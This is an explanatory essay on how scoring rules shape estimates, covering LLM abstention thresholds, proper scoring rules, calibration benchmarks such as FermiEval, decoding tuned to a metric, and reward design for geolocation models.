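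Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, also varied the penalty up to 100 and asked models how confident they were. The models' stated confidence and the share of questions they declined to answer changed little. The researchers then applied the threshold themselves, discarding every answer whose stated confidence fell below it. On Humanity's Last Exam, a very hard set of expert questions, this improved the average score of all ten models at penalties of 10 or more. The researchers took this as a sign that models know something useful about their own uncertainty but fail to act on it.

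That reading is too favourable for these questions, because all ten averages were below zero even after the correction, and never answering would have scored higher still. The stated confidence was often far too high. GPT-4.1-mini's, for example, averaged 91 per cent on questions that it mostly got wrong.

The studies used different models, questions and wording, which may explain why the models responded in one study but not in the others. Wording alone can have a very large effect. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of four small open models on trivia questions. With a stated threshold of 75 per cent, they declined 20 per cent of the questions on average. Adding a line that told them to reply only with an answer or with "I abstain" raised this to 91 per cent. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50 to 90 per cent lowered the share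 declined by 0.8 percentage points.

A rate of 91 per cent has little room to rise, but the models didn't respond properly without the line either, declining 5.5 percentage points less often when the threshold was raised. One version declined 40 per cent of the questions at one threshold but answered them at a stricter one, which no fixed set of beliefs can justify. The models also barely reacted to the threshold when Moon told them the probability that their answer was correct, so poor self-knowledge can't be the whole explanation.

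If a test reports only how often a model declines, readers can therefore mistake a reaction to a phrase for obedience to the rule. Moon recommends also checking whether decisions change with the threshold and which questions the model chooses to answer. The models had at most 8 billion parameters in the main test and 32 billion in the others, so the results may not apply to the largest models. But Moon cites a test in which GPT-4o declined 47 per cent of the questions when told to answer if its confidence was above only 10 per cent.

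Other ways of prompting may help. The prompt in *I-CALM* (2026) states the payoffs, advises the model when to decline, and asks for its confidence. Leaving out the request for confidence made the model decline far too many questions, and leaving out the payoffs or the advice made the answers it gave less reliable.

A separate program can also apply the threshold. Moon asked each model whether its own answer was true, used questions with known answers to convert the replies into realistic probabilities, and kept only answers above the threshold. The share of answers kept fell as it should when the threshold rose, from 46 per cent at a threshold of 50 per cent to 17 per cent at 75 and 4 per cent at 90. The conversion did not always work on other questions. When it was fitted on one set of trivia questions and applied to a set about more obscure subjects, the method did worse at the 75 per cent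 threshold than never answering.

Training with the penalty has a stronger effect than mentioning it. Mohamadi and colleagues trained a small model on logic puzzles, giving it 1 point for a right answer, nothing for declining and a fixed penalty for an error. With a penalty of 1, its error rate fell from about 15 per cent to under 2 per cent, and it declined about 60 per cent of the hard puzzles and 10 per cent of the easier ones. With a penalty of 20, it declined everything. Each version suited roughly the penalty it was trained on, and a single model trained to read the penalty from the prompt responded only weakly. There is little evidence so far that one model can serve every threshold, as the open rubric requires. Whether models can use a stated distance or numerical rule is a further question, because they must then change the answer itself.

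### When only the closest guess wins

Contests can also reward people for choosing an answer they think is less likely. Suppose three people must locate the photograph from the two-place example, and all three give A a 60 per cent chance and B a 40 per cent chance. The closest pin wins a prize, which is split if there is a tie. Two people have already put their pins on A. If the third does the same, all three tie wherever the photograph was taken, and each gets a third of the prize. If the third chooses B, they have a 40 per cent chance of winning the whole prize, which is worth more on average.

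The third contestant should choose B, although A has the better expected GeoScore. With only one rival on A, A would be the better choice, because sharing with one person is worth 50 per cent of the prize. With ten contestants, the stable arrangement is six pins on A and four on B, which gives everyone a tenth of the prize on average. The group's pins then match the probabilities, but four of the ten people have named a place they think is probably wrong.

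The distortion is much smaller when the possible answers form a continuous range. If two rivals both estimate 1,000 piano tuners, and the truth is equally likely to be above or below that, a third contestant can raise their chance of winning from a third to almost half by saying 1,001 instead of 1,000. The rivals then share the remaining chance, so they also have a reason to change their estimates.

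Forecasting contests often ask for probabilities and use a proper scoring rule, under which reporting one's true beliefs gives the best expected score. But it may not give the best chance of finishing first. Suppose 21 people forecast five fair coin tosses and the lowest total squared error wins. One forecaster honestly reports 50 per cent for each toss, so their total error is always 1.25. The other 20 choose 0 or 100 per cent at random for each toss. Their average total error is 2.5, but anyone with at most one wrong call beats the honest forecaster. Each has a 19 per cent chance of doing so, which leaves the honest forecaster only a 1.6 per cent chance of winning. Gambling like the others would raise that to 4.8 per cent.

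*Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters* (Lichtendahl and Winkler, 2007) shows that forecasters who care about beating a rival as well as about their own score should typically exaggerate, reporting probabilities closer to 0 or 1 than they believe. Taken at face value, these reports make even forecasters with perfectly calibrated beliefs look overconfident, but someone who knows how strongly the forecasters are competing can correct for the exaggeration.

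### Contests that reward honest answers

The obvious remedy is to pay each forecaster according to their score instead of awarding a single prize. Lichtendahl and Winkler proposed a version for forecasters who compete for clients. Their joint scoring rules are based on sharing the business among the forecasters, and they make honest reports optimal again.

Sometimes there can be only one winner. Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues (2018), in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions*, solve this with a weighted lottery. If n contestants have scores between 0 and 1, each wins with probability

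(1 + own score − average score of the others) / n.

These probabilities always add up to 1. A contestant's chance of winning rises linearly with their own score, and their report doesn't affect anyone else's score, so the report with the highest expected score also gives them the best chance of winning.

The same lottery works for pins if we divide GeoScore by 5,000. In the example with two rivals on A, a third contestant has a one-third chance of winning by pinning A and about a 28 per cent chance by pinning B, so A is again the better choice.

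Choosing the winner by lottery makes the result depend more on luck. For contests with many questions, Witkowski and colleagues hold a separate lottery for one point on each question, and the contestant with the most points wins. Suppose one of two players outscores the other by 500 GeoScore points in every round. Adding up the scores would always pick the better player. The lottery gives that player a 55 per cent chance of each lottery point, and so about a 59 per cent chance of winning over five rounds and 84 per cent over 101. This version also requires that contestants can't learn anything about one question from the outcome of another.

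### What should a player do in a GeoGuessr duel?

In a GeoGuessr duel, two players try to identify the same location, and the one with the lower score loses health equal to the difference in points. A multiplier can increase the damage in later rounds. The first player to run out of health loses the match.

A player can't change the rival's score, so the pin with the best expected GeoScore also has the best expected difference between the two scores. If the rival chooses A in the two-place example, a player who also chooses A loses nothing. A player who chooses B has a 40 per cent chance of gaining 4,330 points and otherwise loses 4,330, for an average loss of 866. A narrow win or loss counts for little, so the temptation to avoid the rival's choice mostly disappears.

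It returns when health runs low, because damage beyond the last point of health has no effect. Suppose the player has 1,000 health left and the rival 4,000, and the round will end the match if they choose different places. If the rival chooses A, choosing B wins 40 per cent of the time, while choosing A continues the match. The player should choose B if the chance of winning from 1,000 against 4,000 is below 40 per cent, as it probably is between equally skilled opponents. If their health were equal, that chance would be 50 per cent and the player should choose A.

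The leader, by contrast, wants to choose the same place as the trailing player. If the trailing player's chance of a comeback is 20 per cent, neither player can safely be predictable. The trailing player does best by choosing B two times in three, and the leader does best by choosing A two times in three. The trailing player then has a one-third chance of winning.

A multiplier doesn't change the best pin by itself, since it scales gains and losses alike. But it makes each round's damage larger relative to a player's remaining health, so gambling can make sense earlier in the match. A player who starts with 6,000 health survives a difference of 4,330 points at normal damage, but not at 1.5 times damage, which takes away 6,495. Averaging the scores from the early rounds of duels is a better way to compare players' geographical knowledge than counting wins.

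## What changes when the answer is a range or a probability distribution?

A single answer doesn't show how sure the estimator is. In the two-place example, the photograph was taken at either A or B, which are 3,000 km apart. Suppose one person gives A a 60 per cent chance and another gives it 99 per cent. Both put their pins on A, so they get the same score wherever the photograph was taken. A search team would want to know which estimate it had, because at 60 per cent it should keep some people ready to go to B.

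A scorer can ask estimators for a range that probably contains the answer, or a probability for each possible answer, instead of a single guess. The scoring rule must then give them no reason to report more or less certainty than they have.

### When honesty gives the best score

A scoring rule for probabilities is proper if reporting one's true beliefs gives the best expected score, and strictly proper if every other report does worse. The Brier score, which is the squared error of a probability, is a simple example. If an estimator reports a probability q that the photograph shows A, the loss is (1 − q)² if it does and q² if it doesn't. An estimator who believes the probability is p expects a loss of

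p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The last term doesn't depend on the report, and the squared term is zero only when q = p, so the Brier score is strictly proper. If 60 per cent is the right probability, reporting 60 per cent has an expected loss of 0.24 and reporting 99 per cent has an expected loss of 0.39.

Without the squares, the expected loss is p + (1 − 2p)q, which is linear in q. An estimator who is 60 per cent sure would then do best by claiming to be certain, as under the rule Burns proposed.

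Probabilities are calibrated if they match the observed frequencies, so that 70 per cent of the statements given a probability of 70 per cent are true. As *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) points out, calibration doesn't guarantee that an estimator can tell right answers from wrong ones. Someone who knows only that 30 per cent of the test photographs come from Europe can answer "Is this Europe?" with "30 per cent" every time and be perfectly calibrated. Their average Brier score would be 0.21, whereas an estimator who recognised every photograph would get 0.

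### Scoring a range

For a range from L to U that should contain the truth with probability 1 − α, the statistician Robert Winkler proposed this loss in 1972:

(U − L) + (2/α) × (distance from the truth to the range, or 0 if the range contains it).

The first term penalises wide ranges and the second penalises misses. For a 90 per cent range, α is 0.1, so missing by one unit adds as much to the penalty as 20 units of width.

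Raising L by one small step narrows the range by one step but adds 2/α steps of penalty if the truth is below L. As with the caterer's order, the best L is where the reduction in width equals the expected added penalty, which happens when the probability below L is α/2. The same argument applies to the upper end, so the optimal report is a pair of quantiles, with probability α/2 on each side of the range. For a 90 per cent range, these are the 5th and 95th percentiles.

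For Fermi questions, a log scale again makes sense, so the scorer first takes logarithms of L, U and the true value. The rule remains proper because taking logarithms preserves the order of the numbers, so the logarithm of the 5th percentile is still the 5th percentile on the log scale.

The estimator in the earlier piano tuner example had a lognormal belief distribution with a median of 1,000 and a log standard deviation of 1. The table gives the expected loss, in natural logarithms, for five ranges this estimator could report when asked for a 90 per cent range.

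| Range | Chance of containing the truth | Width | Expected penalty | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 exactly | 0% | 0 | 15.96 | 15.96 |
| 368 to 2,718 | 68% | 2.00 | 3.33 | 5.33 |
| 193 to 5,180 | 90% | 3.29 | 0.84 | 4.13 |
| 100 to 10,000 | 98% | 4.61 | 0.15 | 4.75 |
| 1 to 1,000,000 | about 100% | 13.82 | 0.00 | 13.82 |

The honest range has the lowest expected loss, but another range can have a lower loss on a particular question. If the true number is 8,000, the honest range misses by 0.43 on the log scale and its loss is 11.98, while the loss for the range from 100 to 10,000 is 4.61.

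### Why coverage isn't enough

Coverage, the share of ranges that contain the truth, is easier to understand than the Winkler score. But perfect coverage requires no knowledge of the answer, because a range from minus infinity to plus infinity always contains it, as Qin and Andriushchenko point out in *QuantSightBench* (2026).

Requiring coverage of exactly 90 per cent doesn't fix this. An estimator can give an infinite range for nine questions out of ten and an absurd one for the tenth, such as two to three piano tuners in Tokyo. Coverage will be 90 per cent, but none of the ranges will be useful. Low coverage is good evidence that an estimator's ranges are too narrow or in the wrong place, but high coverage means little unless the ranges are also reasonably narrow.

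### FermiEval

Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs are Overconfident*, tested whether language models can give such ranges. Their benchmark, FermiEval, uses questions from the Science Olympiad, an American school competition. One question is how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Each answer is a whole power of ten, in this case 10¹³. The benchmark has 500 test questions and another 500 for adjusting the method.

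The study asked models for ranges at four levels of confidence, from 90 to 99.8 per cent. The main models were GPT-4o-mini, Claude 3.5 Haiku and a small Grok model, chosen because they were cheap. The 99 per cent ranges contained the answer only about 65 per cent of the time. Asking for more confidence hardly raised coverage. GPT-4o-mini's ranges contained the answer 63 per cent of the time at the 90 per cent level, 59 per cent at 95 and 64 per cent at 99.

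Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model uses only a random slice of its own belief distribution each time it answers, and treats that slice as the whole. If the slice holds 65 per cent of the probability, a 90 per cent range would cover about 58 per cent of the full distribution and a 99 per cent range about 64 per cent. This fits the flat coverage fairly well, but a simpler explanation would too, namely that models write ranges of a customary width whatever confidence level is requested. Some of the shortfall may also arise because the official answers to Fermi questions are themselves estimates.

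To correct the ranges, the researchers used conformal prediction. They measured how far outside each range the truth lay on a set of calibration questions. With 500 such questions and a 99 per cent target, the method extends both ends of every new range by the fifth-largest miss. This guarantees the target coverage on average, provided the new questions are like the calibration questions.

Coverage rose to about 99 per cent, and the average Winkler loss fell by 54 per cent for GPT-4o-mini and by 59 per cent across the three models. At the 90 per cent level, the average improvement was only 25 per cent.

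The corrected ranges are probably still of little use. GPT-4o-mini's loss at the 99 per cent level fell from 238 to 109, measured in powers of ten. About one answer in a hundred still falls outside the ranges, so either the ranges span dozens of powers of ten or the few misses are enormous. Giving the range 10⁻²⁰ to 10⁴⁰ for every question would capture the vast majority of the answers and incur a loss of 60 on each. The few answers outside it would add to the loss, but this strategy might still do about as well as the corrected models without reading the questions. The correction shows that the models were overconfident in a predictable way, but it doesn't give them knowledge they lack.

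### Do newer models do better?

Tests from 2026 confirm that models are overconfident when they give ranges. Qin and Andriushchenko asked 11 models for 90 per cent ranges on 1,000 questions about news events that happened after the models' training data ended, such as the size of the 2025 silver shortage. The models could search older news articles. The best model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, gave ranges that contained the correct answer 79.1 per cent of the time, compared with 61.5 per cent for DeepSeek v3.2. Newer models in the same family generally did better. Most models' ranges contained more than 80 per cent of answers between 1 and 10 but less than 65 per cent of answers above 100,000.

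Their results also show why it helps to report both coverage and Winkler loss. GPT-5.1's ranges covered slightly fewer answers than GPT-5.4's (74.6 against 75.3 per cent), but its Winkler loss on the log scale was clearly lower. Claude Sonnet 4.5 gave wide ranges that still missed almost a third of the answers.

Coverage was far lower on questions about population statistics. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) asked 11 models 400 questions, such as what percentage of Germans are extremely conscientious. The models' 95 per cent ranges contained the true value 9 to 44 per cent of the time, depending on the model and how long it was allowed to reason. Larger models did better, but extra reasoning did not consistently help. A conformal correction again brought coverage close to the target for most models. Unlike the FermiEval correction, it stretched each range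 in proportion to its original width, which preserved the advantage of giving wider ranges for harder questions.

In *CausalDS* (2026), 12 models estimated causal effects from data, and their stated 95 per cent ranges contained the true value 39 per cent of the time. The tasks in these studies differ too much to show how much models have improved since FermiEval, but no model in them reached the requested coverage.

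At least some recent models are also overconfident in single answers. In *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026), when GPT-5.6 Sol gave a confidence of 90 per cent or more, its stated confidence averaged about 98 per cent, but it was right only about 82 per cent of the time. Claude Fable 5 was closer to calibrated. A more accurate model isn't necessarily better calibrated. *Uncertainty Quantification for LLM Agents* (2026) compared Gemini 3.1 Pro with a much smaller open model on the same 300 questions, and Gemini was more accurate but had about twice the calibration error.

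### Scoring a whole distribution

A range leaves out much of what an estimator believes, and it can't express a belief such as "Norway or New Zealand". A task can instead ask for the estimator's full probability distribution, and three rules are commonly used to score it.

The logarithmic score is the logarithm of the probability that the report gave to the true answer, or of the probability density if the quantity is continuous. It is strictly proper and penalises misplaced certainty heavily. An estimator who gave the true answer a probability of 10 per cent scores −2.3, one who gave it 0.1 per cent scores −6.9, and one who ruled it out scores minus infinity. Hobor and colleagues used this score with its sign reversed. Their models had supplied only a best guess and a range, so the researchers had to assume the shape of the distribution, such as a normal curve for averages.

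The logarithmic score ignores how far wrong answers are from the correct one. If a photograph shows Copenhagen, an answer that splits its probability evenly between Copenhagen and Stockholm scores the same as one that splits it evenly between Copenhagen and Mexico City.

For numbers, the continuous ranked probability score (CRPS) gives credit for being close. Let F(x) be the reported probability that the answer is at most x, and let y be the truth. The loss is

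∫ (F(x) − 1[x ≥ y])² dx,

where the bracket equals 1 if x is at least y and 0 otherwise. This is the Brier score for the question "Is the answer at most x?", added up over every possible x. Honesty is the best policy for each of those questions, so it is for the total. The same loss can also be written as

E|X − y| − ½ E|X − X′|,

where X and X′ are independent random draws from the report. The first term is the average error of a draw. The second is half the average distance between two draws, and it compensates an estimator for admitting doubt. For a report with all its probability on one number, the second term is zero and the CRPS is just the absolute error.

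In the piano-tuner example, reporting the full distribution gives an expected CRPS of 0.56 on the natural-log scale. Reporting 1,000 with certainty gives 0.80, although 1,000 is the best single answer.

The energy score extends this to maps by replacing the difference between two numbers with the distance d between two places:

E d(X, y) − ½ E d(X, X′).

In the two-place example, a report that gives A a probability q has an energy score loss of 3,000 × (1 − q)² km if the truth is A and 3,000 × q² km if it is B. This is the Brier score multiplied by the distance between the places. If 60 per cent is the right probability, the first estimator should expect a loss of 720 km and the one who claimed 99 per cent should expect 1,176 km, even though their pins were identical.

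It also distinguishes the two reports about Copenhagen. The report that includes Stockholm loses 130 km, and the one that includes Mexico City loses about 2,400 km.

### A gap on the far side of the globe

The energy score with great-circle distance is proper on the whole globe but not strictly proper. An estimator with beliefs Q who reports P instead expects an additional loss of

E d(X, Y) − ½ E d(X, X′) − ½ E d(Y, Y′),

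where X and X′ are draws from P, and Y and Y′ are draws from Q. The rule is proper if this is never negative, and strictly proper if it is zero only when P and Q are the same. *Energy-Tweedie* (2025) states this condition for ordinary flat space, and mathematicians call a distance that satisfies it one of strong negative type.

Lyons (2019), in *Strong Negative Type in Spheres*, considers cutting a globe in half at random. The chance that the cut separates two places is proportional to the great-circle distance between them. The additional loss therefore depends only on how much probability P and Q give to each hemisphere. It adds up the squared differences between these probabilities, so it can't be negative. But it is zero whenever P and Q agree on every hemisphere, even if they differ in other ways.

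Any cut of the Earth into two hemispheres separates two exactly opposite points, unless it passes through both of them. A report split evenly between the points therefore gives half its probability to almost every hemisphere. For example, parts of Spain lie opposite parts of New Zealand. Someone who has narrowed a photograph's location down to a village in Spain or the point opposite it in New Zealand, with equal probabilities, would get a loss of about 5,004 km. That is exactly the loss they would get by spreading their probability evenly over the whole planet, wherever the photograph was taken. *Ball* (2018), which describes software for comparing distributions, gives a similar example with two pairs of opposite points on a circle.

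This seldom matters in practice. Lyons proves that the honest report is still the single best report if no part of the estimator's belief is evenly split between opposite points on the globe. Most land lies opposite sea, so few photographs would produce such a belief. But a model that leaves a little probability everywhere has a small part of this kind, and the score can't be used to check how the model distributes that part.

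Measuring distance in a straight line through the Earth makes the rule strictly proper. The person who chose between Spain and New Zealand should then expect a loss of 3,186 km for an honest report and 4,247 km for spreading the probability evenly over the globe. Taking the square root of the great-circle distance also makes the rule strictly proper. Squaring the straight-line distance does not, because the rule would then depend only on the average position of the reported distribution, as *Machine Learning for Inverse Problems and Data Assimilation* (2024) notes for the general case.

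### How researchers score generative geolocation models

Geolocation models that sample locations for a photograph already produce a distribution that could be scored. The main results in *X Marks the Spot* nevertheless use one draw per photograph and the usual point metrics. The average error of a draw is only the first term of the energy score. A model can reduce that error by giving the same location every time, so the metric rewards a model for understating its uncertainty.

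The paper also evaluates the distribution of locations that the model generates without a photograph, comparing them with the true locations in the test set. Precision is roughly the share of generated locations that lie near true ones. Coverage, which is a different measure from the coverage of ranges, is the share of true locations with a generated one nearby.

| OpenStreetView-5M | Precision | Coverage |
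|---|---|---|
| *X Marks the Spot*, GeoCLIP version | 0.953 | 0.351 |
| Dufour and colleagues' model | 0.841 | 0.590 |
| Random sample of training locations | 0.950 | 0.385 |

The model looks worse than its predecessor on coverage, but it closely matches a random sample of its training data. The United States accounts for 24.9 per cent of the training images and 11.4 per cent of the test images, so a model that learned the training distribution perfectly would still get low coverage. The coverage scores mostly measure how the two sets of images differ. They can't show whether the model is uncertain about the right photographs, because it generates the locations being scored without any photographs as input.

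A proper score for each photograph would be a better test and would need little extra work. The researchers already combined 16 draws per photograph into a single pin. They could also take the average distance from the draws to the true location and subtract half the average distance between pairs of different draws. Averaged over many photographs, this estimates the energy score. They would have to turn guidance off first, because it sharpens the distribution.

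### Do a model's stated probabilities mean anything?

A proper scoring rule gives an estimator its best expected score when it reports its actual beliefs, but the estimator may not know its beliefs or try to maximise its score. When a language model writes "90 per cent", it is generating text about itself, and that text may be wrong. *Position* (2026), which argues for training models to be consistent with themselves, treats stated confidence as a description of the model's own expected behaviour. It notes that this description is often overconfident and can become less accurate after reinforcement learning.

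FermiEval asked GPT-4o-mini for a single power of ten and read off the probabilities the model assigned to the possible answers before choosing one. Sets of answers built from these probabilities contained the truth 85, 89 and 90 per cent of the time at the 90, 95 and 99 per cent confidence levels. The ranges the model wrote out contained it only 59 to 64 per cent of the time, so they expressed much more certainty than the model's own probabilities justified.

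Stated probabilities can also be inconsistent. *Hearsay or Fact?* (2026) cites a finding that when models list several candidate answers with a confidence for each, the figures often add up to more than 100 per cent. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) found that models' stated confidence in an answer was up to 26 per cent higher when the answer was presented as their own rather than the user's. A score for stated probabilities therefore measures what the model states, which is still useful if people will act on it.

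Proper rules, like consistent rules for point answers, can rank imperfect forecasters differently. Suppose ten events all happen. One forecaster gave nine of them a probability of 99 per cent and the tenth 0.1 per cent, while another gave every event 60 per cent. The first has the better average Brier score, with a loss of 0.10 against 0.16, but the second has the better average logarithmic score, at −0.51 against −0.70, because the logarithmic score penalizes the one confident mistake much more heavily.

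The two ways of getting ranges from GPT-4o-mini show the same kind of disagreement. At the 90 per cent level, the ranges the model wrote out had a lower Winkler loss than those based on its answer probabilities (27.9 against 33.3), even though they contained the truth much less often. At the 95 per cent level, where the penalty for a miss is twice as large, the written ranges had the higher loss (55.6 against 52.7).

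## Can a model fit its answers to the metric, and should it be told the rule?

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time and gives every possible next token a probability. In greedy decoding, the software picks the most probable token at each step, which usually produces something close to the model's most likely answer. The most likely answer is the best one to report when only an exact match counts, but often not under squared error, which rewards reporting the mean, or absolute error, which rewards reporting the median.

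*Regression-aware Inference with LLMs* (Lukasik, Narasimhan and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of a model that predicts how many stars a reviewer gave a keyboard. The model assigns a probability of 30 per cent to one star, 30 per cent to three stars and 40 per cent to five stars. The most likely rating, five, has an expected absolute error of 1.8 stars. Answering three, the median, lowers the expected error to 1.4.

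### Turning samples into an answer

The model doesn't need to do this calculation itself. A separate program can do it in three steps:

1. Ask the same question several times in separate conversations, drawing tokens at random according to their probabilities.
2. Treat the answers as a belief distribution in which each one is equally probable.
3. Report the answer with the best average score against them.

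Researchers call this minimum Bayes risk decoding. Suppose a model estimates the number of piano tuners in a city five times and answers 30, 30, 50, 90 and 300. The table gives the expected result of three possible reports if the truth is equally likely to be any of the five answers.

| Metric | Report 30 | Report 50 | Report 100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of an exact match | 40% | 20% | 0% |
| Absolute percentage error | 39% | 52% | 129% |
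| Absolute error | 70 | 66 | 80 |
| Root of mean squared error | 124 | 114 | 102 |

The best report is 30 for the first two metrics, the median of 50 for absolute error, and the mean of 100 for squared error, although the model never answered 100. Five samples are too few for the mean to be reliable. If the last answer had been 90 instead of 300, the mean would have been 58, while the median would still have been 50.

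### How much does it help?

Lukasik and colleagues tested the method on Google's PaLM-2 models, which were a generation old by then. The models predicted star ratings for Amazon products and rated, from 0 to 5, how similar two sentences were in meaning. Each test used 1,500 examples and 16 samples per example. The program reported the median for the star ratings, which were scored by absolute error, and the mean for the similarity ratings, which were scored by squared error.

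The error was 1 to 5 per cent lower than with greedy decoding. The gain was smallest for the largest model, whose error on star ratings fell only from 0.294 to 0.291. Greedy decoding did better in every comparison than the paper's other baseline, which picks the most probable of the 16 samples, so the gains over that baseline are much bigger.

The researchers also sharpened the distribution before using it, by the equivalent of raising each probability to the fourth power and rescaling. They found this useful because the model's probabilities were imperfect. But in their keyboard example, the same sharpening would raise the probability of five stars from 40 to 61 per cent, making the median five, the same as the most likely answer. Whether the optimal report differs from the model's usual answer can therefore depend on how much someone trusts the samples.

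Tomov, Fuchsgruber and Günnemann (2026), in *Task-Awareness Improves LLM Generations and Uncertainty*, extended the idea to answers with more structure, such as lists. For a question with several right answers, they sampled 20 lists and built a new one from every item that appeared in at least half of them. This minimizes the expected number of items wrongly included or left out. With the small model Gemma 3 4B, the new lists averaged 0.73 such mistakes per question, compared with 0.93 for greedy decoding and 0.84 for choosing one of the 20 lists.

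If the samples disagree completely, the new list is empty. For example, suppose three samples list the oceans that border the United States, and one lists only the Pacific, another only the Atlantic, and the third only the Indian Ocean. No ocean appears in half of the samples, so the model declines to answer, even though every sample gave an answer.

The gains were largest when the samples varied most. Trivia questions with a single right answer showed almost no gain, as the theory predicts, because the most likely answer is already optimal for them.

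Fitting an answer to one metric can also make it worse on another. Tomov and colleagues compared the facts in news summaries with those in reference summaries. For the model Qwen3-4B, their method cut the number of mismatched facts from 2.31 to 1.85, but the F1 score, which balances completeness against accuracy, fell from 0.239 to 0.222. Their main experiments don't include answers that are single numbers or places, so they give little evidence of how well the method would work for a Fermi question or a map task.

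### Why thirty answers can be little better than one

For Fermi questions, a model's samples may all share the same mistake. If every sample uses a piano ownership rate of one person in ten when the true rate is one in a hundred, all the estimates will be about ten times too high, and so will their mean and median.

In *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models*, Fortuna and Bertalanič (2026) put 529 Fermi questions to 15 open models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. They combined answers from up to 30 copies of the same model by taking the geometric mean. They measured error in powers of ten and capped it at five.

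A team of 30 had a lower error than a single copy by a median of only 1.7 per cent, and by 5.4 per cent at best. Fortuna and Bertalanič split the error into a part that all of a model's answers to a question share and a part that varies from one answer to the next. If the variances of these parts are A and B, and we ignore any overall bias, the expected squared error of a team of N is

A + B/N.

The median share of A in the total was 90.6 per cent. Thirty answers were therefore worth about as much as 1.1 independent ones.

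They compare the 1.7 per cent with the reduction of 74 to 79 per cent that teams would achieve if a model's errors cancelled out on every question. That is too much to expect of an uncertain model, even an honest one. If the truth behaved like one more draw from the model's answers, A and B would be equal, and averaging could at most halve the squared error. With normally distributed errors on the log scale, a team of 30 would then reduce the average absolute error by about 28 per cent, which is still far more than the observed 1.7 per cent.

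The result also undermines the second step of the procedure, which treats the samples as a belief distribution. With A at 90.6 per cent, the answers are spread only about a third as widely as their errors would justify. In the earlier lognormal example, the optimal report under absolute percentage error was 368, but a program given samples with a third of the proper spread would report about 900.

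One reason may be that each answer is already a best guess. A model that gave the median of its beliefs would answer "about 1,000" every time, however uncertain it was. The researchers had also set the sampling to favour probable tokens. When they removed that setting for four of the models, the typical spread of the answers more than quadrupled, but the error of a team of ten changed by at most about 1 per cent.

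Discussion between copies didn't help much either. After five copies gave and revised their answers over three rounds, their disagreement had fallen by 93 per cent, but the error they shared had barely changed. Copies that revised their answers without seeing the others' improved at least as much. An observer could easily mistake the agreement for evidence that the answer was right.

A mixture of five similarly accurate models had 6.6 per cent less error than teams made up of just one of those models. But none of the 4,928 mixtures tested did significantly better than a team of the single most accurate model. Different models tended to err in the same direction on the same questions. For instance, they all overestimated quantities below about two million and underestimated larger ones.

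A correction learned from questions with known answers can remove a general tendency to guess too high. It raised the median benefit of a team of 30 from 1.5 to 4.3 per cent, but it left the errors on individual questions almost unchanged.

These limits may not apply to the strongest current systems. Fortuna and Bertalanič tested no frontier models, switched off extended reasoning, and used one prompt that asked for the number before the explanation. A model that can look up how many households own a piano could correct the mistake that averaging does not remove.

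### Building the rule in through training

Developers can train a model to give the answers a metric rewards, instead of adjusting its answers afterwards. Ordinary training uses cross-entropy, the logarithmic score with its sign reversed, which is proper but doesn't account for how far a wrong answer is from the right one. *TRACT* (Chiang, Lee and Lukasik, 2025) points out that if the right rating is 1, cross-entropy penalizes probability placed on 5 as much as probability placed on 2.

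The earlier method RAFT instead averages the possible ratings, weighted by the model's probabilities, and penalizes the squared error of that average. TRACT combines this penalty with cross-entropy and has the model write out its reasoning first. Chiang and colleagues tested both on a 7-billion-parameter model that graded written answers from 1 to 5. The average correlation with the reference grades was 0.557 after ordinary training with reasoning, 0.623 with RAFT and 0.650 with TRACT. Averaging the untrained model's ratings gave only 0.247, though that model also had no practice at the task.

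A model trained with RAFT can give an accurate average rating even when its probabilities can't be read as its beliefs. If the right rating is 3, a model that gives 1 and 5 a probability of 50 per cent each has no loss, because the average is 3. The cross-entropy term in TRACT discourages this.

Reinforcement learning can erase the belief distribution. In the version most common in geolocation, the model answers each training question several times, and training makes the answers with above-average rewards more likely. The expected reward is highest when the model always gives the optimal report. In the earlier two-place example, a model rewarded by GeoScore would learn to name A every time, and its samples would no longer show that it had given B a 40 per cent chance.

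### A reward that can favour the less likely country

Wang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *GeoVista*, trained a model that can zoom in on a photograph and search the web before naming a place. It earns 4 points for the right city, 2 if only the state or province is right, 1 if only the country is right, and nothing otherwise. If the model names a city, the expected reward is

P(country) + P(state) + 2 · P(city),

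where each P is the probability that this part of the answer is right.

Suppose a model assigns a 60 per cent probability to a photograph being from India and 40 per cent to its being from Sri Lanka. If it is from India, six cities in different states are equally likely, so each has a probability of 10 per cent overall. If it is from Sri Lanka, it must be from Colombo. Naming one of the Indian cities has an expected reward of 0.6 + 0.1 + 0.2 = 0.9, while naming Colombo has an expected reward of 0.4 + 0.4 + 0.8 = 1.6. Training on this reward therefore favours the answer Colombo, even though the model assigns India the higher probability.

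In this example, the rewards would favour India if the ratio between the levels were below about 1.29. Wang and colleagues chose a ratio of 2 as a compromise, which gives rewards of 4, 2 and 1. They tried no other value because training was expensive.

A reward based on names also doesn't measure how close an answer is. Answering San Francisco for a photograph of Los Angeles earns 2 points for the right state, despite being about 560 km off, while answering Malmö for a photograph of Copenhagen earns nothing, although the cities are less than 30 km apart.

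The partial credit helped the model learn. When Wang and colleagues rewarded only the right city, the median error was 4.11 km instead of 2.35 km. The published figures imply that even the share of correct cities was lower, at 68.7 instead of 72.7 per cent of the 1,142 test images. The difference is about two standard errors if the results are independent. A likely reason is that when all the model's attempts at a photograph name the wrong city, a city-only reward gives them all zero, so training can't reinforce the better ones. A reward can therefore help a model learn even if it isn't the metric people care about.

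### Distance rewards and threshold rewards

In *Vision-Language Reasoning for Geolocalization*, Wu, Fang and colleagues (2026) reward their model, Geo-R, based on how far its guess is from the true location. The reward falls in straight lines from 1 for a perfect pin to 0.5 at 750 km, 0.2 at 2,500 km and 0 at 20,000 km. This is close to GeoScore divided by 5,000, which is 0.61 at 750 km and 0.19 at 2,500 km. Like GeoScore, the reward falls more slowly at longer distances, so it never favours a compromise between two places.

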